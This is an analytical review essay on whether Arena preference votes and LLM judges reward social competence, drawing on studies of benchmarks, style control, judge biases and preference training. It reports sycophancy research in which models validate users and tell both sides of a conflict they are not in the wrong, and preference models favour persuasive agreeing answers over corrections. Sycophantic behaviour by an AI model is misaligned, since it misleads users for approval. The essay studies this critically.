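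One possible explanation is that most Arena prompts don't involve emotions. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 33,000 published Arena prompts. A small language model marked 2,680 of them, about 8%, as useful for assessing emotional intelligence. Using 100 of these prompts raised the correlation with the human ranking only to 0.52. In a ranking of nine models, two adjacent models swapping places can cause a change that small.

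The 0.52 is based on one LLM judge's rankings of answers to emotional prompts, not on Arena votes. The published conversations did not include answers from the nine models, so Zhao and colleagues generated new ones and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. Visitors to the site might vote differently on these answers.

The 8% figure is a useful rough estimate of how many Arena prompts are social in a broad sense. The standard was loose enough that one of the marked prompts is a request to write a professor an email turning down a place on a PhD programme. Prompts that require a model to infer something the user hasn't said are probably rarer.

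The correlation of 0.48 is weak evidence against the Arena, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 by the usual approximation. The comparison with the council is also uneven. The council judged the same kind of answers to the same set of dilemmas as the human raters did, whereas Arena voters saw different answers to different prompts. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that the council may have scored high mainly because the task was narrow.

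The human raters also agreed with each other only 51.9% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would. Zhao and colleagues count two ratings as agreeing if they favour the same answer, however strongly. Averaging many such ratings can still produce a usable ranking, and the council's ranking would be unlikely to correlate with the human one at 0.92 if the human ranking were mostly noise. So disagreement between raters probably does not explain the Arena's low correlation.

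A more serious problem is that the human ranking is itself a preference score. The raters read about somebody else's conflict and chose the advice they liked better, without finding out whether it helped. They described the winning answer as emotionally intelligent in 60.9% of cases, as actionable in 55.1% and as clear in 52.9%. But none of the statements about empathy that Zhao and colleagues examined, such as that the answer considered the writer's mental state, was especially true of the winners. The 0.48 therefore relates general preferences to preferences about advice, neither of which directly measures social competence.

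Answer length also affected the council's results. The prompt suggested a limit of 250 words. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked second of these models in the Arena, averaged 115 words and came last in the council's ranking. An older version of GPT-4 averaged 173 words and came eighteenth. Across the nineteen models with both an Arena rating and a council score in the published tables, the rank correlation between the two is 0.30. Without the two models that wrote the shortest answers, it rises to 0.63.

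The Qwen models also stand out. The largest came first with the council but only twentieth in the Arena. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it gained from being compared with a smaller Qwen model. If we also leave out the three Qwen models, the correlation rises to 0.86. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from five models, and answer length or the choice of reference model could explain much of it. The higher figure is not a better estimate, though, because dropping models after seeing the results can inflate a correlation.

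### How a simulated person feels

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models in conversations of several turns. A language model played a person in need of support, with a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. One person might only want to vent, while another might want help with a moral dilemma without being judged. After each reply, the simulated person updated an emotion score and decided what to say next. The tested model's score was the average final emotion score over 100 conversations. This test is closer to the job-seeker's situation than a multiple-choice test, since a model does well only if it works out what the person wants and responds to it.

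Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with the Arena ratings of eleven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the Arena but fourth with the simulated people, while GPT-4.1 ranked ninth in the Arena but second with the simulated people. They conclude that social cognition is "orthogonal to generic helpfulness", meaning unrelated to it. *SocialArena* (2026) also distinguishes social intelligence from problem solving.

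Their own numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.68, whereas unrelated measures should have a correlation close to zero. Much of the correlation comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, which were at the bottom of both lists. Without them, it is about 0.42. These results suggest that the Arena separates models that handle these conversations badly from the rest, but is a poor guide to which of the others handles them best.

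The emotion scores also need confirmation from real people. Zhang and colleagues report that the scores correlate at 0.82 with a standard questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships, but DeepSeek-V3 both played the simulated people and filled in the questionnaire.

A simulated person can also feel better without having received good help. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8 and a later version scored 79.9, the highest result. The gain could come from a warmer tone as well as from better understanding.

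### Which abilities votes follow

Researchers can also study the Arena by asking which abilities its ratings track. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tests and applied factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence. If the same models do well on several tests, the method treats those tests as signs of one underlying factor. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are connected. The analysis produced eight factors, which Maimon and colleagues named with the help of language models, based on the tests with the highest loadings.

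Thirteen of the models also had Arena ratings. The average of a model's eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its Arena rating, but the separate factors varied widely:

| Factor | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialised question answering | 0.65 |
| Long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgement | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
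| Instruction following | 0.25 |
| Precision and fidelity | 0.12 |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 |

The social factor's weak correlation with votes (0.39) is very limited evidence about whether voters reward reading other people well, because the factor measures less social skill than its label suggests. Its strongest positive loading is only 0.38, for a test of recognising toxic comments, and the next is 0.33, for MMLU. None of the 44 tests measures theory of mind. DailyDialog, which involves recognising emotions and intentions in everyday conversation, loads at 0.78 on general language understanding, the factor that correlates most with votes. The correlations therefore don't clearly show that voters give some weight to social judgement but much more to general language ability.

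Maimon and colleagues suggest that the figure of −0.81 arises because models trained to be cautious and neutral seem less helpful to voters. That may be true, but the top scorers on this factor include Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, two small, early models that voters could dislike for many other reasons.

High correlations are also easy to find with only thirteen models. HotpotQA, which tests answering questions from Wikipedia articles, correlated with the Arena at 0.97. Maimon and colleagues take this as evidence that Arena preferences depend heavily on this kind of question answering, but I doubt that HotpotQA captures almost everything voters want. More likely, it separates these models well by general ability, and the best match among 44 tests is also partly due to luck.

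### Whether social tests agree with one another

Votes can track social competence only if the tests of it measure something in common. Saxena and colleagues compared three small models on four tests of theory of mind and found that the best model depended on the test. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *On Emergent Social World Models*, which tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Average accuracy on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.68, so models that were better at inferring mental states also tended to be better at working out what speakers meant.

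General ability could also explain this, and Tsvilodub and colleagues partly checked for it. They tried to predict each model's pragmatics score from its size and whether it had training beyond the base model. Adding a theory-of-mind score improved the prediction more than adding a score on two general language tests did. Those tests cover grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, but not broad knowledge or reasoning, so this check is weaker than holding scores on a test like MMLU constant.

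In 20 of the models, the researchers also identified the internal units that responded differently to stories about mental states than to similar stories without them. They then set these units to zero, up to 1% of a model's total. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and it fell more than when they zeroed the same number of units that had not responded differently. Accuracy on grammar and sentence inference did not clearly fall. However, the models also got worse at tracking where objects were. The two social abilities may therefore share a general skill of following what happens in a story, and not only a way of representing minds.

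Tsvilodub and colleagues included no preference scores, and all their questions were multiple choice. Their result is relevant to preference votes mainly because it means a researcher could combine many social tests into one score that is more reliable than any single test.

That combined score might still be hard to tell apart from general ability. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games against one another, including games of bargaining, bluffing and finding hidden opponents. The rules determined who won, so no judge had to assess the conversations. The models' overall ratings had rank correlations of 0.89 with ToMBench and 0.83 with FANToM, a test of what people in a conversation know and believe. But the ratings also had a correlation of 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so, as with EQ-Bench, it is hard to separate social skill from general ability.

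A narrower measure separated social tests from knowledge tests more clearly. In the game Chameleon, all the players but one know a secret word and have to give clues that show they know it without revealing it. He et al. measured how often each model kept the word out of its clues. This rate correlated at 0.85 with FANToM, and a similar measure in the game Spyfall correlated at 0.91. Both measures correlated with MMLU-Pro and GPQA at only 0.34 to 0.51. To keep a secret, a player has to consider what the others could work out from a remark, and general knowledge seems to be of limited help with that.

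Model rankings also differed widely from game to game. The smallest model came last overall but first in three games. Ratings in the economic games were almost unrelated to MMLU-Pro, partly because strong models played some of them badly. GPT-5-mini, for example, accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half in the bargaining game. He et al. did not compare any of these results with Arena ratings. For that comparison, secret-keeping would be a more informative measure than the overall rating, because general ability explains less of it.

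### Newer models and larger samples

No one seems to have published a correlation between votes and independent social tests for the models that lead the Arena in late 2026. Some newer tests would not provide independent evidence. The third version of EQ-Bench replaced the emotion ratings with difficult roleplays, which an LLM judge compares in pairs to give each model an Elo score. The roleplays cover more of social competence, but the Elo score is also a preference score, so it could agree with Arena ratings because voters and the judge favor the same style of answer.

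*Analysis*, a results page for the benchmark AttuneBench, includes more recent models. The benchmark uses 200 conversations, and one thing it checks is whether a model can name the emotions a participant feels at each turn. The eleven models scored between 49.7 and 54.9. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from 2024, scored 52.2, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both scored 50.2. Models may have improved very little at this since 2024 while becoming much better at the tasks people vote on. But the scores are so close together that the test may be poor at separating models.

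A larger sample would help more than another small comparison. If votes and social skill have a partial correlation of 0.3 after controlling for general ability, a study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 48 models, the number Tsvilodub and colleagues tested, the correlation would have to be about 0.4 for the same chance of detection. The Arena has rated more than 400 models, although some are no longer available to test and many are close relatives that add little independent information. The study would also need several measures of general ability. If it controlled only for MMLU scores, any general ability that MMLU misses could make votes and social scores appear to be directly linked.

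## What human raters and AI judges reward

Comparing whole models makes it hard to separate social skill from general ability, because models differ in many ways at once. Comparing single answers avoids part of this problem. Researchers can change one property of an answer, such as how confident it sounds, and see whether people or LLM judges choose differently. They can also search thousands of past choices for properties that the chosen answers share.

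### Confidence and perceived errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well quality ratings reflect errors. Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request's contents lowered it much less.

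The researchers also slipped in some answers to the wrong question. These were irrelevant but no less factually accurate than the other answers. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, so a poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of details. This is a problem for scoring social skill separately, because raters asked to score empathy might give high scores to the answers they already liked.

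In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They checked part of the output themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68.

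The correlation does not show that confidence causes high ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. The cautious instruction also had the model write as if it didn't know the topic, which could have made the answers worse. The mismatch between perceived and actual errors is better evidence, because it shows that tone changed what people believed about the content.

None of these tasks required the models to understand another person. Social competence often involves admitting ignorance. A model that asks the job-seeker "Has anyone written back?" instead of giving a page of confident proofreading tips shows that it lacks information. If raters treat hesitation as a sign of error, they may mark such questions down. Hosking and colleagues did not test clarifying questions, so this is only a guess.

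### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth or the user's interest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in hh-rlhf, an Anthropic training dataset of human choices between two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful. A regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

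Agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of a win, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agrees with the user. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing answer over the bare correction 95% of the time, though the bare correction's lack of explanation could account for much of this figure. The agreeing answer usually lost to the explained correction, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

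Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool raters but does not measure how much people like hearing that they are right. An Arena voter who believes the misconception would have both reasons to choose the answer that agrees with it.

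Most requests for personal advice contain no false fact to agree with. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore define a broader social sycophancy, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that would challenge it. ELEPHANT measures four forms of this:

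- Validation: telling users that their feelings or views are right.
- Indirectness: hedging instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing: accepting the user's description of the problem without questioning it.
- Moral sycophancy: siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking.

On 3,027 advice questions, the eleven models validated the user in 72% of answers, compared with 22% of answers written by people online. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. People online may be blunter than a good adviser would be, so matching their rates is not necessarily the right goal. When the models were given each side of the same conflict in the first person, they told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases on average, which is harder to defend.

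Cheng and colleagues compared chosen and rejected answers in preference data to see whether people's choices encourage this behaviour. They used 1,445 advice questions from three datasets and 10,000 random pairs from hh-rlhf.

| Share of answers, % | Advice: chosen | Advice: rejected | hh-rlhf: chosen | hh-rlhf: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38 | 33 | 5 | 4 |
| Indirectness | 58 | 54 | 47 | 41 |
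| Accepted framing | 18 | 19 | 55 | 55 |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. If whether one answer validates the user is independent of whether the other does, exactly one answer would be validating in 0.38 × 0.67 + 0.62 × 0.33, or about 46%, of the advice pairs. The validating answer would win in 0.38 × 0.67 / 0.46, or about 55%, of those. If the two answers in a pair tend to be alike, fewer pairs would differ and the figure would be higher, but this is still a much weaker preference than the word "sycophant" suggests.

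Some of that preference may also be reasonable, since telling someone who has been treated badly that their anger makes sense can be the socially competent response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) repeated the comparison on votes from Chatbot Arena and two other datasets, this time accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Chosen answers were again somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

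The results on framing matter more for the job-seeker, who presented the letter as a grammar problem when a perceptive answer would question that. In both sets of data, chosen answers accepted the user's framing about as often as rejected ones did, so on average people neither rewarded nor punished a model for questioning how they described their problem. They may have liked useful challenges and disliked tactless ones, with the two effects cancelling out. Either way, a preference score computed from such choices would be a poor measure of this skill.

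### Length, formatting and tone in Arena votes

Arena voters see a finished answer, with its headings, lists and bold type. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a way of estimating how much such features contribute to a model's rating. The ordinary rating formula predicts a vote from the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds terms for the differences between their answers:

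log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four *z* values are the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each γ measures how strongly one of these differences predicts a win. The regression fits the models' strengths and the γ values together, so when long answers win more often than those strengths predict, it attributes the extra wins to length.

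LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the values to make the γ coefficients comparable.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of the normalised value is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation beats an equally strong rival about 56% of the time. That advantage is equivalent to about 43 rating points, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

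The adjustment changed some ranks considerably. The table shows five models in August 2024:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational. Working through a maths problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Style control can't separate these two effects, so it may unfairly lower the score of a model whose longer answers were better.

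In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model labelled the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to prompts such as "Roast me". Once the regression included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

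So operators can adjust for tone to some extent, but adjusting for flattery is much harder. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem, and one answer praises all of it while the other is just as warm but says that the last verse doesn't work. A classifier would probably label both "positive", and if they are also similar in length and layout, every *z* value will be close to zero. The flattering answer then keeps any advantage it has with the voter. To remove that advantage, a classifier would have to judge whether the poem deserved the praise, but Arena instructs its classifier to ignore the user's messages and look only at how the chatbot writes.

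Style control can also overcorrect. It uses one coefficient for each tone across all conversations, although a cheerful answer may suit a birthday speech and hurt somebody whose father has just died. Because the regression doesn't distinguish a tone chosen to fit the conversation from one that fits by luck, a model that adapted its tone skilfully would lose part of the credit for it, just as a model that is always cheerful would.

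### LLM judges in 2023 and now

An LLM judge's choices can depend on features that should not matter, such as padding. Zheng and colleagues tested this for MT-Bench in 2023, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the original ones. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%).

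To test whether the order of answers affected the verdict, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed the judge both answers in one order and again in the other. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. This was a hard test, because two answers from the same model can be almost indistinguishable even to people.

These figures still circulate, but they are for models more than three years old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They counted how many verdicts each change flipped, beyond those that flip when the judge sees the same prompt again. Swapping the answers flipped 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two older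 judges, and at most 6 in 100 for any of the newer ones.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared AI judges on the MT-Bench answers. Swapping the order of the two answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts across 16 judges, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. In a wider group of 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

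But position bias is still large in some settings. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of LLM judges' verdicts, depending on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, found a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Low position bias on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge is reliable on another.

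Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both presentation orders. This prevents position bias from producing false wins, but turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. The rule has little effect when one answer is clearly better. However, if the only difference is that one answer reflects an understanding of a hint, the judge's verdict may change with the order. The comparison then counts as a tie, and the skill does not affect the score.

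Norman and colleagues also give a better estimate of how well judges agree with people. Judges that matched the human choice on about 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but ties probably explain most of it, since the percentages exclude comparisons that people called ties. GPT-4's 66% agreement with people in 2023, which includes ties, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. This is a fairer baseline than the rough figure of 0.7 for votes without ties, but it is still far above what Lushtaku and colleagues found for recent Arena prompts.

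The evidence on length has changed even more. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found a correlation below 0.011 between each judge's verdicts and the difference in answer length. This is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer, so the measure may be missing something. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a clearer test, padding answers on purpose, and found that Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In the October 2026 tests, all five new judges penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer.

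Emotional tone still changes judges' verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues used versions of maths and science answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The 2026 judges reacted to the tone at least as much as older judges did, and so did typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical model of this kind fell from 99% to 42%.

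These judges seem to give lower scores to emotional language, whereas Arena voters reward it. But a person might also mark down a sad explanation of a maths problem, because it is strange. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. To test whether a judge recognises an appropriate tone, researchers would need prompts that call for a particular one, such as a message from somebody who has just lost a job.

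### Length as a pragmatic fault

Grice's maxim of quantity is to say as much as is needed and no more. Hosking and colleagues cite it as a reason to count repetition as an error. Someone who always prefers the longer answer applies only the first half of the maxim. When this preference decides votes, a model can gain rating points by saying more than is needed, a mistake that a competent speaker would avoid.

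Saying too much can also mislead, because listeners assume that a speaker has a reason for every remark. If the job-seeker asks for a grammar check and gets two corrections followed by a page of proofreading tips, they may wrongly conclude that nobody has replied because the letter was careless, even if every tip is true.

One could reply that the preference for long answers is not a bias, because many users want the detail. Someone learning English may want to know the rule behind each comma, and a reader can skim a long answer more easily than a listener can interrupt a long speech. A user who gets too little detail has to ask for more in another turn, and most early Arena conversations had only one turn. How much detail is "needed" depends on what the user wants, and the voter is often in the best position to know that.

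Arena's data can't show whether voters needed the extra detail in most conversations or were impressed by length whether they needed it or not, because either would produce a positive coefficient for length. Padding experiments are more informative because the added text contains nothing new, so no reader can need it. They show that some judges from 2023 rewarded this clear breach of the maxim and that the newest ones don't.

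Repetition is only the most obvious breach. The padding tests include nothing like unwanted proofreading tips, which are new, accurate and related to the topic. To mark such tips down, a judge would have to infer what this user wanted.

### Judging and producing pragmatic language

A judge can only reward pragmatic skill that it recognises, and a model that uses language well may not be good at judging it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the two abilities on the same items. Each model had to produce an appropriate answer or word (as a "speaker") and judge whether a given answer or sentence was appropriate (as a "listener").

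The first of the three tasks used questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" A good speaker points out that France has no king. The second task tested small choices of wording, such as "the sun" rather than "a sun". The third required drawing a conclusion from several statements, which is closer to logic than to what linguists usually call pragmatics. The first two tasks were in German.

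Many of the 14 models, especially the smaller, open ones, did better as listeners than as speakers. On the wording task, Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a listener. The strongest models did better as speakers on that task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when they judged sentences.

Success on an item as a listener did not reliably predict success on it as a speaker. The two were closely linked on one set of false-assumption questions, where GPT-4o rejected the assumption in 60.9% of the cases it judged correctly and 4.9% of the others. On the wording task, the relation was reversed. GPT-4o chose the right word in 64.4% of the items it had judged correctly and in all of those it had misjudged.

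Some of the listeners' advantage comes from the design. In the false-assumption task, the listener's prompt stated the false assumption, whereas the speaker had to notice it. Mistral-7B's accuracy on one dataset rose from 2% as a speaker to just over 30% as a listener, but the listener chose from three labels, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. Some models also failed to follow the answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a readable verdict on only 5% of the logic items, so its low score as a listener there is almost no evidence of how well it judges.

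The results are partly encouraging for LLM judges, because a model may recognise a good answer that it could not have written. But a model's high rank in chat does not prove that it judges well, as GPT-5's results on the wording task show. Sieker and Zarrieß recommend checking judges separately for each task.

An ordinary preference test is also harder for the judge than the false-assumption task was, because nobody tells the judge what the user has wrongly assumed or left unsaid. The judge sees the request for a grammar check and two answers, and has to notice the forty unanswered letters itself before it can reward the answer that mentions them.

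## What preference training does to social behaviour

Developers also train models on raters' choices, so even a slight preference for answers without questions could produce a model that rarely asks any. Researchers can check for this by comparing the same model before and after preference training, which rules out differences in size or pretraining.

Most chat models go through three stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but answers requests poorly. Supervised tuning then teaches the model to imitate example answers. Preference training usually comes last.

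### Explaining what a speaker means

On some tests of pragmatics, each stage of training helps. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested six open models after each of the three stages. In one of their 1,300 items, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks if the other is going to the gym. One possible reply is a plain yes that admits to slacking off lately. The other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke that suits people who know each other well. The model has to explain what the speaker means by one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other.

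GPT-4.1 graded each explanation from 1 to 10 against a reference that GPT-4o had written and three annotators had approved. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, and most preference-trained models scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of the same model:

| Model | Supervised beats base, % | Preference-trained beats supervised, % |
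|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 80.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4 | 76.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2 | 92.3 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B | 73.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-70B | 61.3 | 90.4 |

Preference training helped all six models, but these win rates are themselves preference scores. A model that has learned to write answers that judges prefer should win more often on almost any task that involves explaining something. Two trained annotators agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1 on a sample (kappa of 0.56 to 0.73), so the gain doesn't just reflect GPT-4.1's own preferences. But the models may have improved more at writing explanations than at understanding people. A comparison task with no social content would help to separate the two, but Yu and colleagues did not include one.

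The study also includes a test that needs no judge, in which the model answers yes or no about what an indirect reply implies. The OLMo-2 base models got 70.5% to 75.5% right, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3 in an earlier study. Much of the ability therefore seems to come from pretraining. The comparison covers only base models, although results for the later training stages would have been clearer evidence than the win rates.

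### Training on pragmatic preferences

In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used preference training to teach pragmatics directly. They took multiple-choice questions about social situations and implied meaning, and treated the right option as the chosen answer and each wrong option as a rejected one. They compared DPO on these pairs with supervised tuning on the right options alone, starting from three chat models.

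For each pair, DPO tries to reduce the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(right)/p₀(right)) − log(p(wrong)/p₀(wrong))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1. At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The formula compares two complete answers to the same prompt and does not include how the conversation continues.

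Wu and colleagues also argue that multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of pragmatic ability. In one of their examples, Llama-2-13B picks the right option, but its own answer to the same question misses the point. They therefore had GPT-4 grade the model's free-form answer and the annotated right answer, and calculated

score = (total of the model's grades / total of the annotated answers' grades) × σ(average length difference / τ)

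The length difference is the annotated answer's length minus the model's, and τ sets how much it matters. The second factor is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and falls as the model's answer gets longer, so padding can't raise the score.

The two formats sometimes disagreed. On one test set, Llama-2-13B did worse in multiple choice after DPO than after supervised tuning, but human judges clearly preferred its answers after DPO. Twelve volunteers ranked four answers to each of 192 questions, with 4 points for the best and 1 for the worst:

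| Answer | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Pythia-6.9B-Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.75 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| After supervised tuning | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| After DPO | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.66 |
| Annotated answer | 2.34 | 2.72 | 2.83 |

DPO beats supervised tuning by 0.47 to 0.76 points, but it beats the original models by only 0.06 to 0.37. If each model accounted for a third of the questions, the difference between two scores for the same model has a standard error of about 0.2. The advantage over supervised tuning is then fairly secure, but the improvement over the original models could be chance. Supervised tuning may have done badly because many annotated answers are very short. For example, the annotated answer to how Austin would feel after a bad sunburn is "Burned." A model that imitates such answers will seem curt to a human judge.

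DPO had the opposite fault. One question asks for the punchline of a joke in which a woman wants her ashes scattered over the local mall. The annotated answer is that her daughter will then visit twice a week. After DPO, Llama-2-13B gave a long account of shoppers in the food court trying to find the source of the smell. GPT-4 gave this answer 4 points and the annotated one 9.

In a further experiment that came closer to interaction, a model described an image and a second program had to find that image among others. The program's first guess was right for 31.0% of descriptions before training, 30.5% after supervised tuning and 31.9% after DPO. The gain is small, and the training didn't require the model to consider its listener, because the preferred captions were those that matched the image best, whether or not they would distinguish it from the others.

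These results suggest that preference training can improve pragmatic answers when the labels reward the right interpretation. Scores on general exams and maths mostly held steady. Ordinary preference data records which answer somebody liked, and that answer may not reflect the right interpretation.

### Grounding acts in recorded conversations

A model can explain a stranger's joke well and still fail to check what its user means. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, using recorded conversations between people: 100 each of emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In each conversation, the supporter, teacher or persuader is the expert.

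At each of the human expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and the model wrote the next message. The conversation it saw always contained the expert's earlier messages rather than its own, so each expert message had a model-written counterpart based on the same history.

GPT-4 then labelled the messages for three grounding acts: clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant, follow-up questions, which ask for more, and acknowledgements. The table gives the percentage of the expert's messages that contained each act:

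| Conversation | Follow-up: human | Follow-up: GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgement: human | Acknowledgement: GPT-3.5 | Clarification: human | Clarification: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

In one support conversation, a person who is leaving for a new job says that their friends at work are upset about it. The human supporter replies that this can be awkward and asks, "Are you happy about the new position?" GPT-3.5 responds with sympathy and the advice that communication is key to healthy relationships. Like the proofreading tips for the job-seeker, this advice is reasonable but comes before the person's needs are clear.

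Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. This is the average of three reductions: 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifications. The reductions calculated from the rates in the table, averaged over the three kinds of conversation, are about 48%, 76% and 95% respectively, which average 73%. The 77.5% figure is therefore roughly right, but the gap in follow-up questions is smaller than reported, and it almost disappears in the English lessons.

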